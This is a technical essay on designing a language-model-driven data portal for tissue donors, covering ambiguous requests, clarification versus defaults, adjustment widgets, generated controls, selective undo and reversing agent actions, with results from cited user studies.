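The rule for categories works because each house has one type. In the donor portal, one donor can give several samples, so "donors with liver and kidney samples" could reasonably mean donors with both or donors with either. If 50 donors gave liver samples, 40 gave kidney samples and 15 gave both, the first meaning matches 15 donors and the second matches 75. A developer should check whether a record can have more than one value before copying the rule. The filter should also show which meaning it used, such as "liver *or* kidney", and let the user switch to the other.

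### Adding to earlier filters or replacing them

Evizeon decides what to do with earlier conditions by comparing the fields in the old and new requests. Here are its rules, applied after "old donors with liver samples":

| Where the field appears | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the new request | *Continue*: add the condition | "men" adds a filter for sex |
| Only in the earlier request | *Retain*: keep the condition | The age limit stays in place |
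| In both, with different values | *Shift*: replace the old value | "kidney" replaces liver |

These rules work well for short follow-ups. If the user types "kidney", they almost certainly don't want to lose the age limit. A full sentence such as "donors with kidney samples" is harder. If 14 of the 40 kidney donors are 65 or over, and five of those 14 also gave liver samples, there are four possible results:

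| Reading | Donors |
|---|---|
| Start again with kidney only | 40 |
| Keep the age limit and accept either organ | 27 |
| Keep the age limit and replace liver with kidney | 14 |
| Keep the age limit and require both organs | 5 |

Hoque and colleagues found that people disagreed about when old conditions should disappear. In their first study, eight of the 12 people working through set tasks kept editing one complete request, and expected a condition to disappear when they deleted its words. Evizeon instead retained any condition that the new request didn't mention. Under the same rule, a donor portal user who shortened "old donors with liver samples" to "donors with liver samples" would still see 18 donors instead of 50.

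Three others replaced the text with short follow-ups. One of the 12 said users know whether they want the system to remember, but "there's nothing about your question that indicates why it would be so". Another suggested that a complete sentence should clear everything.

In the second study, nine other people explored the data freely, and 35% of their requests depended on earlier ones. Clearing the filters every time would have broken those requests. No participant relied only on editing a complete request.

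Hoque and colleagues suggest using the length of a request as a clue, and dropping conditions when a request only leaves out the words for them. Neither method is certain to work, so the portal should also show which filters it carried over, such as "Kept from your last request: age 65 and over", with buttons to remove that filter or start again.

### Asking, applying a default or showing several results

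If a user asks YAC about donors' age and death, the model can call ClarifyVariable, which displays a question and a list of the fields that might match, with a description of each. Lange and colleagues report that users appreciated these questions. For the ambiguous phrase "old donors", YAC instead applies a default filter that the user can adjust.

Asking users which field they meant works well because there are only a few options and they usually know the answer. Asking doesn't work as well for a vague word like "old", because the user may not have an exact age in mind. Asking about everything is also slow. Setlur and colleagues describe an early charting system that kept asking questions until the user had completely specified a request, so people went through several exchanges before they saw any data.

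Defaults get a result on the screen immediately, but one person who tested Eviza was "irritated by the assumptions the machine makes" and would have preferred to be more explicit.

Showing several results works best when each one is small. The portal could put "60 and over: 24 donors" and "70 and over: 11 donors" beside the main list of 18, and let the user click on either. The user doesn't need to know the answer in advance and can see how much the choice matters. There would be too much to compare if the portal showed full charts, or eight readings instead of three.

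### How well language models ask questions

Most recent research on ambiguous requests concerns models that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took 600 precisely worded database tasks and made them ambiguous, for example by using vague terms such as "elderly people" or deleting definitions the model would need. The tasks had an average of 3.89 ambiguities each. A second language model played the user and answered the first model's questions.

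In 2025, GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest flagship model, completed 8.67% of the tasks when it had to ask first and then write the query, and 17.00% when it could decide for itself whether to ask, read the documentation or try a query. Newer models may do much better. The scores also reflect more than the ability to ask, because each task required two correct queries and ended if the model failed the first. Several models improved steadily when they had more chances to interact.

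The benchmark is biased towards asking for clarification, because Huo and colleagues made sure that no ambiguous request could be solved without it. The simulated user also has a definite answer to every ambiguity, while real users often don't and may be happy with a reasonable default and a slider to adjust it.

A model can ask the right question and still misuse the answer. In *ABISS* (2026), a benchmark with eight categories of ambiguous and unanswerable questions, models often wrote the wrong query even after getting useful information from the user. Telling the model which category a question belonged to helped a lot, but success on ambiguous questions remained low. A portal can partly avoid this problem by having ordinary code apply the answer. If the user clicks on `cause_of_death`, the software can put that field directly into the operation.

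*AmbiSQL* (2025) presents a system that detects ambiguous phrases in a request, classifies them and asks the user multiple-choice questions about them. When a request contains several ambiguities, a system also has to choose which to ask about. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) proposes giving each reading a probability and asking the question expected to reduce the uncertainty most.

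A system can measure the uncertainty in a request in bits. A choice between two equally likely readings has 1 bit of uncertainty, while a choice where one reading is 95% likely has 0.29. Suppose "deaths" is equally likely to mean either of two fields, but the model is 95% sure about both "age" and "weight". The total uncertainty is 1 + 0.29 + 0.29 = 1.58 bits. Asking about "deaths" removes 1 bit, so the system should ask that question and use defaults for the other two terms. But this method doesn't account for the harm a wrong reading would do. It is more important to ask about a 5% chance of deleting the wrong records than about a 50% chance of drawing the wrong chart.

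### When a question is worth its cost

A designer can include the harm by comparing expected costs. This is the expected-utility approach that Horvitz used for LookOut in 1999. If *p* is the probability that the user has a particular goal, the expected utility of acting is:

```
p × (value of acting if the user has the goal)
  + (1 − p) × (value of acting if the user doesn't)
```

Asking and doing nothing have similar formulas, and comparing the three options typically gives two thresholds for *p*. The system does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one. The thresholds depend on the situation. For example, an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should be surer before it acts.

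Horvitz's formula assigns a single value to acting on a wrong guess. That was reasonable for LookOut, since a user would be likely to notice an unwanted calendar window. A wrong filter is easier to miss, so the harm it does depends heavily on whether the user notices it.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The default reading is right 80% of the time. Answering a question takes the user 8 seconds, and fixing an error they notice takes 4 seconds. An error they don't notice adds 300 seconds of work on average, because they may have to redo later work.

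```
Ask:                                                  8.0 s
Default, users notice 90% of errors:
    0.2 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 300)                   =   6.7 s
Default, users notice 60% of errors:
    0.2 × (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 300)                   =  24.5 s
```

The default is better if users notice 90% of errors, but asking is far better if they notice only 60%. The two options are equally good at about 88%.

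Even when users notice 90% of errors, the errors they miss account for 6.0 of the 6.7 seconds lost per request. Making corrections instant would save only 0.7 seconds per request, while raising the share of errors that users notice to 95% would save 3.0. Designers should therefore prioritize making the default visible over making it quick to change.

The same calculation can be used to evaluate showing several results. Suppose the counts for other cutoffs take 1 second to read and raise the share of errors that users notice from 60% to 90%. The expected time lost falls from 24.5 seconds to 7.7, slightly less than with asking.

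The estimate for asking is a little low because it assumes that the model always uses the answer correctly. If the model misuses 5% of answers and users notice 60% of those errors, the estimate rises to 14.1 seconds, still below the default's 24.5. But if the portal remembers the answer and the user asks about "deaths" ten times in a session, one 8-second question adds only 0.8 seconds per request.

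Usage logs can show how long people take to answer questions and fix errors, but not how many errors they miss, because people don't act on errors they haven't noticed. If users rarely change the default, it may be a good default or they may not be checking it.

### Choosing a response for each ambiguity

| Ambiguity | Usual response | When to ask instead |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Apply the best match and show a menu of similar fields | The wrong field would give an equally plausible result |
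| Value | Apply the best match and list the others | Several values match equally well and the results differ a lot |
| Vague word | Apply a default with a slider, and show nearby counts | The action is hard to reverse, as in "delete the old donors" |
| How conditions combine | Write out "and" or "or" in the filter, with a switch | One reading gives far more records than the other, and users miss the switch |
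| What happens to earlier filters | Keep them after a short follow-up, and list what was kept | A complete new sentence could mean a fresh start, and the user has many filters to lose |

Two ambiguities of the same kind can need different treatment, depending on whether the user would notice a mistake. If the portal charts `gestational_age_value`, which records weeks of pregnancy, instead of the donor's age, the chart will show ages below about 42 and the user will probably notice, so a default is fine. But age at donation and age at diagnosis can differ by only a few years, so the wrong chart would look normal, and the portal should have the user choose.

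## Building controls that correct a change

A user who meant 70 by "old" can see from the filter that the portal used 65. The quickest fix is to change the number there with an *adjustment widget*, a control that describes a change the model made and lets the user alter it. YAC provides these for filters and charts. In a filter's widget, the user can change the table, the field and the permitted values.

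### Turning arguments into controls

Since every operation has a type and explicit arguments, ordinary code can choose a control for each argument:

| Argument | Control | In the donor portal |
|---|---|---|
| Range of numbers | Slider, with boxes for typing exact values | Age 65 and over |
| Categories | Checklist | Liver, kidney, uterus |
| Field | Menu of fields of the same type | Age at donation, age at diagnosis |
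| Yes or no | Switch | Include donors with no recorded age |

The code also needs values from the data, because the slider should run from the youngest donor's age to the oldest's, and the checklist should include only organs that appear in the samples table.

*RAGE-Vis* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a chart editor in which a language model selects the settings that a request concerns. Fixed rules then give each number a box, each colour a colour picker and each piece of text a text field, so the same kind of setting always gets the same control.

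The field menus in YAC's chart widgets offer only fields of the same data type as the current one, and they leave out fields that the chart calculates. Matching the type isn't enough for a filter, because switching from age to weight would turn "65 and over" into "65 kg and over", which is valid but means nothing. The portal should keep the limit when both fields are ages and clear it otherwise.

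### Moving the age limit from 65 to 70

The widget for the age filter could look like this:

```
Age    18 ───────────●─────── 94    65 and over
Set by the assistant from "old"     18 donors
```

The slider shouldn't keep its own copy of the number. It should read 65 from the application state and change it only by sending an operation, so that it can't disagree with the rest of the screen. When the user drags it to 70:

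1. The widget sends a `set_range` operation with a minimum age of 70, the user as its author and the current state version, 8.
2. The portal checks the operation and replaces the old limit, which produces version 9.
3. The portal filters the tables again and updates every chart, caption and count.
4. The widget reads the new limit back from the state and redraws itself.

If the seven donors who drop out gave 11 liver samples between them, the screen changes as follows:

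| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Age filter | 65 and over | 70 and over |
| Label on the widget | Set by the assistant from "old" | Set by you |
| Organ filter | Liver | Liver |
| Donors | 18 of 200 | 11 of 200 |
| Samples | 27 of 600 | 16 of 600 |
| Chart of causes of death | 18 people | 11 people |

The slider also passes through 66, 67, 68 and 69 on the way. The portal should update the counts at each value, because the user may want to stop at one of them. It should record only one operation, when the user lets go, so that a single correction doesn't add five entries to the history.

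### Linking the widget to a chart

In YAC, the user can also filter by selecting part of a chart, and ordinary code decides what kind of selection each chart allows. If one axis shows a number from the source data, the user can drag to select a range. If both axes do, the user can draw a box to set both ranges at once. If neither axis shows such a number, the user selects categories. YAC then keeps the selection and its filter widget synchronized.

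If a developer makes the chart and the widget update each other directly, each change could trigger another in a loop. It's safer for both to send operations to the state and redraw from it. The chart should also keep the donors below the cutoff visible in grey. If they disappear when the user selects ages 70 and over, the user can't drag back across them to include them again.

In YAC, Lange and colleagues gave the model's filters the same form as the user's own to show that both have the same effect. Someone who has adjusted their own filter therefore already knows how to correct the model's. The 12 experts who tried YAC enjoyed filtering with the widgets, but the study had no version without widgets, so it can't show how many more errors people corrected with them.

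### Generating controls on request

YAC's developers could design its filter widgets in advance because there are only two kinds of filter. A chart can have hundreds of settings, and showing a control for each would make the few that the user needs hard to find. *DynaVis* (Vaithilingam, Glassman and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to create controls as people need them.

A user of DynaVis can ask for larger x-axis labels turned by 60 degrees. DynaVis makes the edit and adds a panel for adjusting the size and angle. The user can also ask for a control without making an edit. For each control, the model writes the HTML that displays it and a JavaScript function that updates the chart when the user adjusts the control. The software checks this code and repairs some errors. Controls that filter data also get an on/off switch, so the user can compare the chart with and without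 the filter.

In the study, 24 people each edited one chart with DynaVis and another with a version that had typed commands and some ordinary controls but no generated controls. Each task had five parts, such as trying several line widths or showing only two companies' share prices.

| | With generated controls | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Typed commands per task | 2.67 | 8.4 |
| People who failed one part | 2 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
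| Average time per task | 6 min 36 s | 7 min 22 s |
| Rating of how well the AI understood them, out of 7 | 6.04 | 4.95 |

The difference in time wasn't statistically significant, but 23 of the 24 participants preferred DynaVis. They used the generated controls about 13 times per task, often to try several values before choosing one. Ten people typed a rough edit and then refined it with the control. Nine others asked the model only for controls and made all the edits themselves.

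Eight of the nine failures happened because the model, GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote dates in a format that the charting software couldn't read. Developers can now prevent such errors by constraining the model's output, so we can't infer much about current models from the difference in failures. The other failure is more relevant. A participant without generated controls wanted to change a filter from Microsoft and Apple to Microsoft and IBM, but the model added a second, conflicting filter instead of editing the first. With a checklist, the participant could have unticked Apple and ticked IBM.

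The study also compared generated controls mainly with typing. If the donor portal already has a permanent age slider, generating another one may not help.

### Newer systems with generated controls

*TailVis* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) keeps the generated controls and also lets users click on part of a chart to get standard controls for it. Users can widen the selection, for example from one bar to every bar for Asia. For each generated control, the model supplies a type, such as a slider, and the location of the setting it changes, which are easier to check than the code DynaVis generates.

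Twelve people completed 90% of a set of small edits with TailVis and 69% with DynaVis, which ran on the same model. They typed an average of 12 commands with TailVis and 20 with DynaVis. But they used the standard controls more than the generated ones, so much of the benefit probably came from clicking on an object and immediately getting the right options. The tasks also favoured clicking, because the researchers described objects by their appearance, such as "the most separated species", to stop people from pasting the instructions into the text box.

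Models can now generate whole interfaces too. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people preferred generated interfaces to chat replies for most topics, and for 93.8% of requests about data analysis. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) also found that people strongly preferred generated interfaces to ordinary text replies when generation time was ignored. Neither result shows whether people can correct errors with the generated controls.

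Some generated controls don't work. In *TaskArtisan*, Chen and Pavel (2026) had six professionals make tools with Claude Artifacts, which generates small applications from typed requests. A business analyst made one meant to turn business formulas into database queries. It seemed to work well on the sample formulas, but it couldn't process new ones because the model had written the examples into the code. The donor portal should test a generated slider before showing it, by moving it in a copy of the portal's state and checking that only the intended filter changes.

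### Correcting the steps of an interpretation

Users can correct a mistake with a widget only if the mistake has a widget attached. *XNLI* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore shows each step between a typed request and the resulting chart. If a user asks for "low budget and high gross movies" and gets a chart with only two points, the list of steps shows that the software filtered for films with "high" in their titles.

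The list covers the fields XNLI used, the operations on the data and the design of the chart. It gives the number of records before and after each operation, such as 709 films before a filter and 352 after. Pointing at a filter highlights the words that produced it, and a yellow background marks any field or operation that XNLI inferred or found ambiguous. The user can edit the steps directly, and XNLI then suggests how to word the request next time. For example, if the user changes an average to a sum, it suggests including a word such as "total".

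Twelve people reproduced six charts with XNLI and six with a version that had no explanations or controls for correcting steps. Their average accuracy was 96% with XNLI and 81% with the other version. They were also slightly faster with XNLI (540 seconds versus 600), but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

In the study, XNLI returned 95 results that participants hadn't expected. They looked at the explanation in 79 of these cases, and in 42 they also used the controls or the wording suggestions. They preferred the controls for small fixes, such as changing a filter's limit, and usually retyped the request when several steps were wrong.

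The accuracy result doesn't separate the effect of seeing the steps from that of being able to edit them. Participants could also see the correct chart, which made errors much easier to notice. XNLI used an older language parser that depended on particular keywords, so its wording suggestions mattered more than they would with a current model. The donor portal could still suggest more specific wording. For example, after the user moves the limit to 70, it could suggest typing "donors aged 70 and over" next time.

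### Choosing which settings to show

Showing every argument would make even a simple filter tedious to read. A reasonable rule is to show the values the model chose itself, such as the 65, and keep the rest behind an "edit" button. For example, the checklist of organs can start closed because the user typed "liver".

Correcting one setting can make another one wrong. If the model gave a chart the title "Donors aged 65 and over", that title becomes false when the user moves the limit to 70. RAGE-Vis deals with this by separating *target fields*, the settings that the user asked to change, from *affected fields*, which may need to change with them. For example, when a user adds a month of data to a chart, the panel also includes the subtitle, which gives the range of dates. Each affected field comes with a short reason. The donor portal can go further by calculating the age in a title from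 the state.

Kang and colleagues had 32 people use RAGE-Vis and a reduced version that didn't show affected fields or suggested designs. People typed 4.28 requests per task with the full system and 6.25 with the reduced one. Charts made with the full system were no better, scoring 8.20 out of 10 compared with 8.36. Everyone used the full system first, so practice may have helped them with the reduced one. That could explain the full system's slightly lower score, but it also makes its lower number of requests more convincing.

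Two experts judged that only 0.84% of the affected fields were unnecessary. That figure doesn't measure how many necessary fields were missing, which matters more here because users are less likely to notice a missing field than an unnecessary one.

Designers can also let users decide which phrases get controls. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a writing tool that turns phrases in a prompt into controls, so "funny" becomes a slider and "3 paragraphs" becomes a counter. Users can highlight any other phrase to give it a control, or remove controls they don't want. In the donor portal, clicking "old" in the request could open the age slider.

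### Keeping controls without cluttering the screen

DynaVis keeps every control it generates, with the newest at the top. This lets people return to an earlier edit, but five of the 24 participants thought the controls could become overwhelming in a long session. In the TailVis study, one person said DynaVis's stacked controls "felt worthless to revisit". RAGE-Vis saves space by making one panel per request and putting the older panels in a drop-down list, but the user has to remember which request changed which setting.

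It's better to have one control per active filter than one per request. Suppose a user makes 40 requests that affect six fields, one of which is an age limit. Adding a panel for each request would produce 40 panels, several of them for the age limit, while the filter bar needs only six controls. When the user removes a filter, its control can disappear too. Older chat messages can link to the current control instead of each containing another slider.

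Some controls are worth keeping after the first use. Chen and Pavel compared their tool for building reusable controls with Claude Artifacts. The 12 professionals in the study took longer to set up their first analysis with Chen and Pavel's tool, but repeated it faster. The donor portal could let users pin the age slider if they need it in every session.

*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on agents that work in the background, argues that familiar controls should stay stable and that an interface shouldn't silently give one a new effect. Suppose the user types "use age at diagnosis instead". If the slider is still labelled "Age", the user could easily forget that it now filters a different column. The portal should change the label to "Age at diagnosis" and highlight it briefly.

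### Applying a correction to later requests

A corrected limit should carry over to short follow-ups, like any other filter. It's harder to decide what "old" should mean the next time the user types it.

XNLI saves users' choices between fields. After a user specifies that "rating" means a film's IMDb score, later requests use that score by default. DataTone stores corrections in a similar way. Saving choices makes sense for a menu, because picking an option usually shows what the user meant by the word.

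Moving a slider is weaker evidence of what someone means by "old". Someone who drags the limit from 65 to 70 may have meant 70 all along, but someone who drags it to 62 to reach 20 donors may still think of 65 as old. The portal can't distinguish these cases from the movement alone, so it should keep its default for "old" and offer a small button such as "Use 70 for 'old' from now on".

### Donors who are male or over 60

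Adjustment widgets can make only the corrections that the underlying operations can express. Lange and colleagues give the example of finding donors who are male *or* over 60, which is impossible in YAC because its filters can be combined only with "and".

Suppose 110 of the 200 donors are men, 104 are over 60, and 58 are both. The correct answer is 110 + 104 − 58 = 156 donors. Here is what the user can get from the two widgets:

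| Sex | Age | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Over 60 | 58 |
| Men | Any | 110 |
| Any | Over 60 | 104 |
| Any | Any | 200 |

The user wants both a man of 30 and a woman of 80, so moving the slider to another age doesn't help. The widgets have to allow both sexes and both ages, but then they also allow a woman of 30, whom the user doesn't want.

A person using XNLI also asked for a way to combine conditions with "or". The donor portal could add an "all of these / any of these" switch between filters, and an operation that both the switch and the model can use. Setting the switch to "any of these" would return the 156 donors.

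One switch for the whole filter bar wouldn't be enough, though. If the user also wants liver samples, setting every filter to "any" would add donors who have liver samples but are neither male nor over 60. The portal needs to let the user group the sex and age filters, set that group to "any", and require liver samples separately:

```
All of these:
    Organ: liver
    Any of these:
        Sex: male
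        Age: over 60
```

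## Undoing changes and restoring earlier states

Adjustment widgets help when the model made roughly the right change, but sometimes the user wants to remove a change completely or return to the state from ten minutes ago. Removing a filter is easy, but undo gets harder when the user has made other changes since, when the model has used the filtered list to edit records, or when an action has had effects outside the application.

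### Inverses, snapshots and replay

Suppose the portal's history looks like this:

```
1  assistant   age filter      none → 65 and over
2  assistant   organ filter    none → liver
3  user        chart colours   one colour → by sex
```

The portal could reverse operation 1 by running its *inverse*, which removes the age filter. This works only if the portal saved the old value, because an operation that sets the limit to 70 doesn't show whether the limit was 65 or 62 before. The portal also has to save which donors the operation changed. If the model adds a "shortlist" tag to 18 donors and two of them already had it, the inverse should remove only the 16 tags that the model added.

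Another method is to save a *snapshot*, a copy of the whole state, before each change and restore it when the user presses undo. Placemark's *How we implement undo/redo to make maps fearlessly*, a developer's account of building a map editor, warns that full copies take up a lot of space, although software can reduce this by sharing the unchanged parts between copies. A list of filters is tiny, so the portal could keep thousands of snapshots of it. The bigger problem is that a snapshot restores everything, so going back to the state before operation 1 would also discard the user's chart colours.

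The portal could also undo a change by replaying its log. Prakash and Knister (1992) describe a history list in which running operations A, B, C and D in order, from the state before A, produces the current state. To undo operation 1 in the example, the portal would start from the state before it and run only operations 2 and 3. It should replay the logged operations, not the user's typed requests, because the model's output might use a different age for "old". It must also skip any operation with an outside effect, or undoing a filter could send an old email again.

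Many systems combine logs and snapshots. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that restores earlier states of an agent's long-term memory, the facts it keeps between sessions. The software stores both a log and a snapshot for every change, which takes more space but makes restoring an earlier state fast.

### Undoing one change and keeping the later ones

Undo in most applications is *linear*: the user can reverse changes only in order, starting with the latest. To remove the age filter in the example, the user would first have to undo the chart colours and the liver filter, then redo both by hand. *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects* (Berlage, 1994) proposed *selective undo*, which reverses one earlier command by applying its reverse to the current state "if that is meaningful". The software considers only the command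 and the current state, not what happened in between. With selective undo, the user could remove the age filter alone, and the list would grow from 18 donors to the 50 with liver samples.

The condition that an undo be meaningful matters when the user has since edited the same value. Suppose they dragged the age limit from 65 to 62. The inverse of the model's operation removes the age filter, so it would delete the user's 62 as well. Before applying an inverse, the portal should run the same kind of test it uses to reject outdated proposals. If the current value isn't the one the operation set, the portal should leave it alone and tell the user why.

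Selective undo by inverse and by replay can give different results, and people don't consistently expect either one. For *Selective Undo Support for Painting Applications* (2015), Myers, Lai and colleagues asked nine Photoshop users about a drawing in which someone paints a star and then duplicates it. All nine thought the copies should stay if the software undid the painting of the original star. Under strict replay the copies would vanish, since there would be nothing to copy. But if the star had been recoloured before it was duplicated, all but one expected undoing the recolouring to change the copies' colour too, which requires replay. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most participants agreed that their preference depended on the situation.

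Myers and colleagues also tested two ways of displaying selective undo. One added an entry such as "selective undo of step 5" to the end of the history, and the other gave every step a checkbox that the user could untick. All eight participants strongly preferred the checkboxes and found the extra entries confusing. The donor portal's history list could likewise give each change a checkbox.

### What one undo should cover

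One press of undo should reverse both operations that came from the request "show me old donors with liver samples". The portal can do this by giving all operations from a request the same identifier, while each filter keeps its own remove button. Editors for human users already group small changes. According to its documentation, *Editor Undo History*, SlideSpeak's presentation editor merges keystrokes into bursts and starts a new undo step when the user pauses, begins a new word or moves to a different text box.

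Grouping makes it more likely that an undo will run into the user's own edits. The portal can avoid erasing them by checking each operation in the group separately:

| Since the request, the user has | Undoing the request should |
|---|---|
| Changed nothing | Remove both filters |
| Moved the age limit to 62 | Remove the liver filter, keep 62, and offer a button to remove it |
| Removed the liver filter | Remove the age filter |
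| Added a filter for men | Remove both of the model's filters and keep the one for men |

In the second row, a user who expects all 200 donors will still see a shorter list, so the message has to give the reason: "Removed the liver filter. Kept the age limit because you changed it to 62."

The keyboard shortcut for undo can be ambiguous when the user and the model are both making changes. If the model finishes a task while the user is writing a note, pressing Ctrl+Z might remove the model's filters instead of the user's typing mistake. A reasonable rule is that Ctrl+Z reverses the user's own last change, while a separate button beside each of the model's requests reverses that request. The button's label should describe the effect, such as "Undo: remove 2 filters, show all 200 donors".

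Some people will ask for an undo in the chat, as three of the experts who tried YAC did. The model should then call the same function as the undo button, because it may get a filter wrong if it reconstructs the old state by issuing new ones. For a vaguer request, such as "go back to before I looked at kidneys", the software has to find the right version. Su and colleagues do this by storing a short description of each change, searching the descriptions for the best match and restoring that version. The donor portal could show the matching version and let the user confirm it.

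The portal should record an undo as a new operation with a new state version. In ordinary linear undo, the software discards undone changes once the user does something new. A user who tries a cutoff of 70, undoes it and then changes a chart can no longer redo the cutoff. If the portal records the undo as a new operation, the user can still find the cutoff in the history.

### Tags that outlast the filter

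So far, the model has only changed what the screen shows. Suppose the user now types "tag these donors as shortlisted", and the model adds a tag to all 18 records. The filters determined which donors were tagged, but removing a filter doesn't remove the tags.

What happens next depends on how the portal stored the operation. It could store the 18 donors' identifiers, or it could store the instruction "tag everyone in the list" and run it again whenever an earlier step changes:

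| After tagging, the user | With stored identifiers | With the instruction run again |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the age filter | 18 tags in a list of 50 donors | 50 tags |
| Raises the cutoff to 70 | 18 tags, 7 of them on donors who no longer qualify | 11 tags |
| Lowers the cutoff to 60 | 18 tags, and 6 matching donors without one | 24 tags |

Running the instruction again is dangerous if the user has removed a filter just to look around, because it then tags 32 more people. Myers and colleagues saw the same problem with the paint bucket, a tool that fills an area with colour. When people undid the shape under a fill, the replayed fill usually spread over the whole background, which nobody wanted. Some participants said the tool should remember the area it had originally filled, which is equivalent to storing the 18 identifiers.

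Stored identifiers have a less visible problem, because donors can keep their tags after they drop out of the list. With the cutoff at 70, the seven donors aged 65 to 69 are still tagged but no longer listed. If the user later exports all shortlisted donors, the export will contain 18 people when the user may expect 11.

The designer has several options:

- **Leave the tags and point out the mismatch.** The portal shows "7 shortlisted donors are no longer in this list", with buttons to view them or remove their tags.
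- **Remove the tags automatically.** The shortlist always matches the filters, but the user may have already contacted some of those donors.
- **Block the change until the user deals with the tags.** This prevents a mismatch, but it would make the age slider useless for exploring.
- **Turn the shortlist into a saved filter.** It then updates itself, but the user can't add a donor by hand without an exception to the rule.

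The first option is the best default because it doesn't destroy anything and the user can fix the mismatch with one click. A saved filter is better if the user asked for a list that stays up to date. To show the message, the portal needs to record which filters were active when the model added the tags. The log already records who added each tag, so "remove their tags" can skip any the user added by hand.

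If one request both filtered and tagged the donors, undoing the request should remove the filters and the tags together. Moving the slider afterwards is a separate action, and the user may only be exploring.

### When the order of steps matters

The portal can remove either filter, regardless of which was applied first. Each filter keeps a fixed set of donors, and the list shows the donors in both sets. Filtering by age and then by organ gives the same 18 donors as filtering in the reverse order.

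"Keep the ten oldest" doesn't work this way, because the ten it keeps depend on who is already in the list. Suppose three of the ten oldest donors in the whole table gave liver samples:

```
liver samples, then the ten oldest:   200 → 50 → 10 donors
the ten oldest, then liver samples:   200 → 10 →  3 donors
```

Suppose the user follows the first sequence and then removes the liver filter. If the portal replays the remaining step, it shows the ten oldest of all 200 donors. Seven of the ten people are different, but the count is still 10, so the user could easily miss the change. If the portal had stored the ten identifiers instead, removing the filter would leave the list unchanged, and the label "ten oldest" would be wrong.

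The portal should therefore recalculate the ten and show "7 of these 10 donors are new". It should also display steps like this in order, as in "the 10 oldest *of the donors with liver samples*". Ordinary filters can stay in an unordered bar. Averages, rankings and anything else the software calculates from the current list need the same treatment as the ten.

### Which actions software can reverse

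Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes according to what it takes to reverse them. Here they are with examples from the donor portal:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The action changes nothing outside the model's context | Counting donors |
| Reversible | An inverse restores the previous state exactly | Setting a filter, adding a tag |
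| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but another action can make the result acceptable | Emailing a tissue bank, then sending a correction |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of a record |

Zhai and colleagues call the first class "idempotent", which is confusing because programmers use that word for actions that have the same effect whether performed once or many times. Setting the minimum age to 60 is idempotent in that sense, but it changes the state.

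Whether an action is reversible can depend on the rest of the system. Adding a "shortlisted" tag to a donor's record is reversible until someone sets up a nightly job that emails the hospital of every donor with that tag. After the job runs, removing the tag doesn't unsend the email. A developer should check what else uses a value before labelling a change to it as reversible.

Zhai and colleagues mainly argue that reversibility limits how well an agent can adapt when the user changes their mind partway through a task. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since an agent can't unsend an email however well it plans. They also propose that the agent find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, go back to just before it, compensate for it, and plan the rest again. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this gave results about as good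 as starting over and discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

The rule can leave outdated tags in place. Suppose an agent filters the donors, tags 18 of them and emails a tissue bank about all 18, and the user then says "only people over 70". The rule goes back to just before the email. It doesn't check reversible actions for conflicts, so it keeps the filter and the tags and relies on the model's new plan to correct them. The portal should check for outdated tags itself.

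Developers can often make an action safer by changing the tool that performs it. If the application waits 30 seconds before sending an email, the user can cancel it during that time. If "delete" moves a record to a trash folder for 30 days, the user can restore it exactly. An action that still can't be undone needs the user's approval beforehand.

Sometimes the user shouldn't be able to restore a record. If a donor withdraws consent, the portal has to delete their data from the snapshots, the log and the trash folder too. Otherwise, someone could press undo a week later and restore the data.

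### Sagas and compensating actions

In the 1980s, database researchers worked out how to handle actions that have no exact inverse. Long transactions held on to parts of a database and delayed other transactions, so Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting each one into a sequence of short transactions, called a *saga*. The database guarantees that either every step finishes or it runs *compensating* transactions to make up for the steps that finished.

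Suppose the user asks the model to order the 27 liver samples from the 18 donors, and the last of three steps fails:

```
reserve the samples   →   charge the fee   →   book a courier (fails)
release the samples   ←   refund the fee   ←
```

The compensating actions run in reverse order. They leave the user without an order or a charge, but they don't fully restore the earlier state. While the samples were reserved, another researcher may have seen they were unavailable and gone elsewhere. The refund may take days to arrive, and the tissue bank may keep a cancellation fee.

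A compensating action, such as a refund, can also fail. If the refund request times out, the portal has to record that it has neither released samples nor confirmed a refund, then try again without refunding twice. The portal can use the same process when a user changes their mind after the order has gone through.

The button for cancelling an order should be labelled "Cancel order ($40 fee)" rather than "Undo", so the user knows what will happen. The history should then show both the charge and the refund, because both will appear on the bank statement.

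### What rollback systems for agents restore

Researchers on language-model agents have studied reversing changes much less than storing and retrieving information. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, while only 27 had any way to roll back changes. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after something went wrong, or what resources it took.

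The figure of 27 is approximate. When a second person labelled part of the collection, the two labellers agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as having rollback. The count also combines reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues say the last is the rarest. Even so, a few misclassified works couldn't account for the gap between 27 and 269. The survey covers agents' memory and related topics, so it doesn't show how many ordinary applications have a working undo button.

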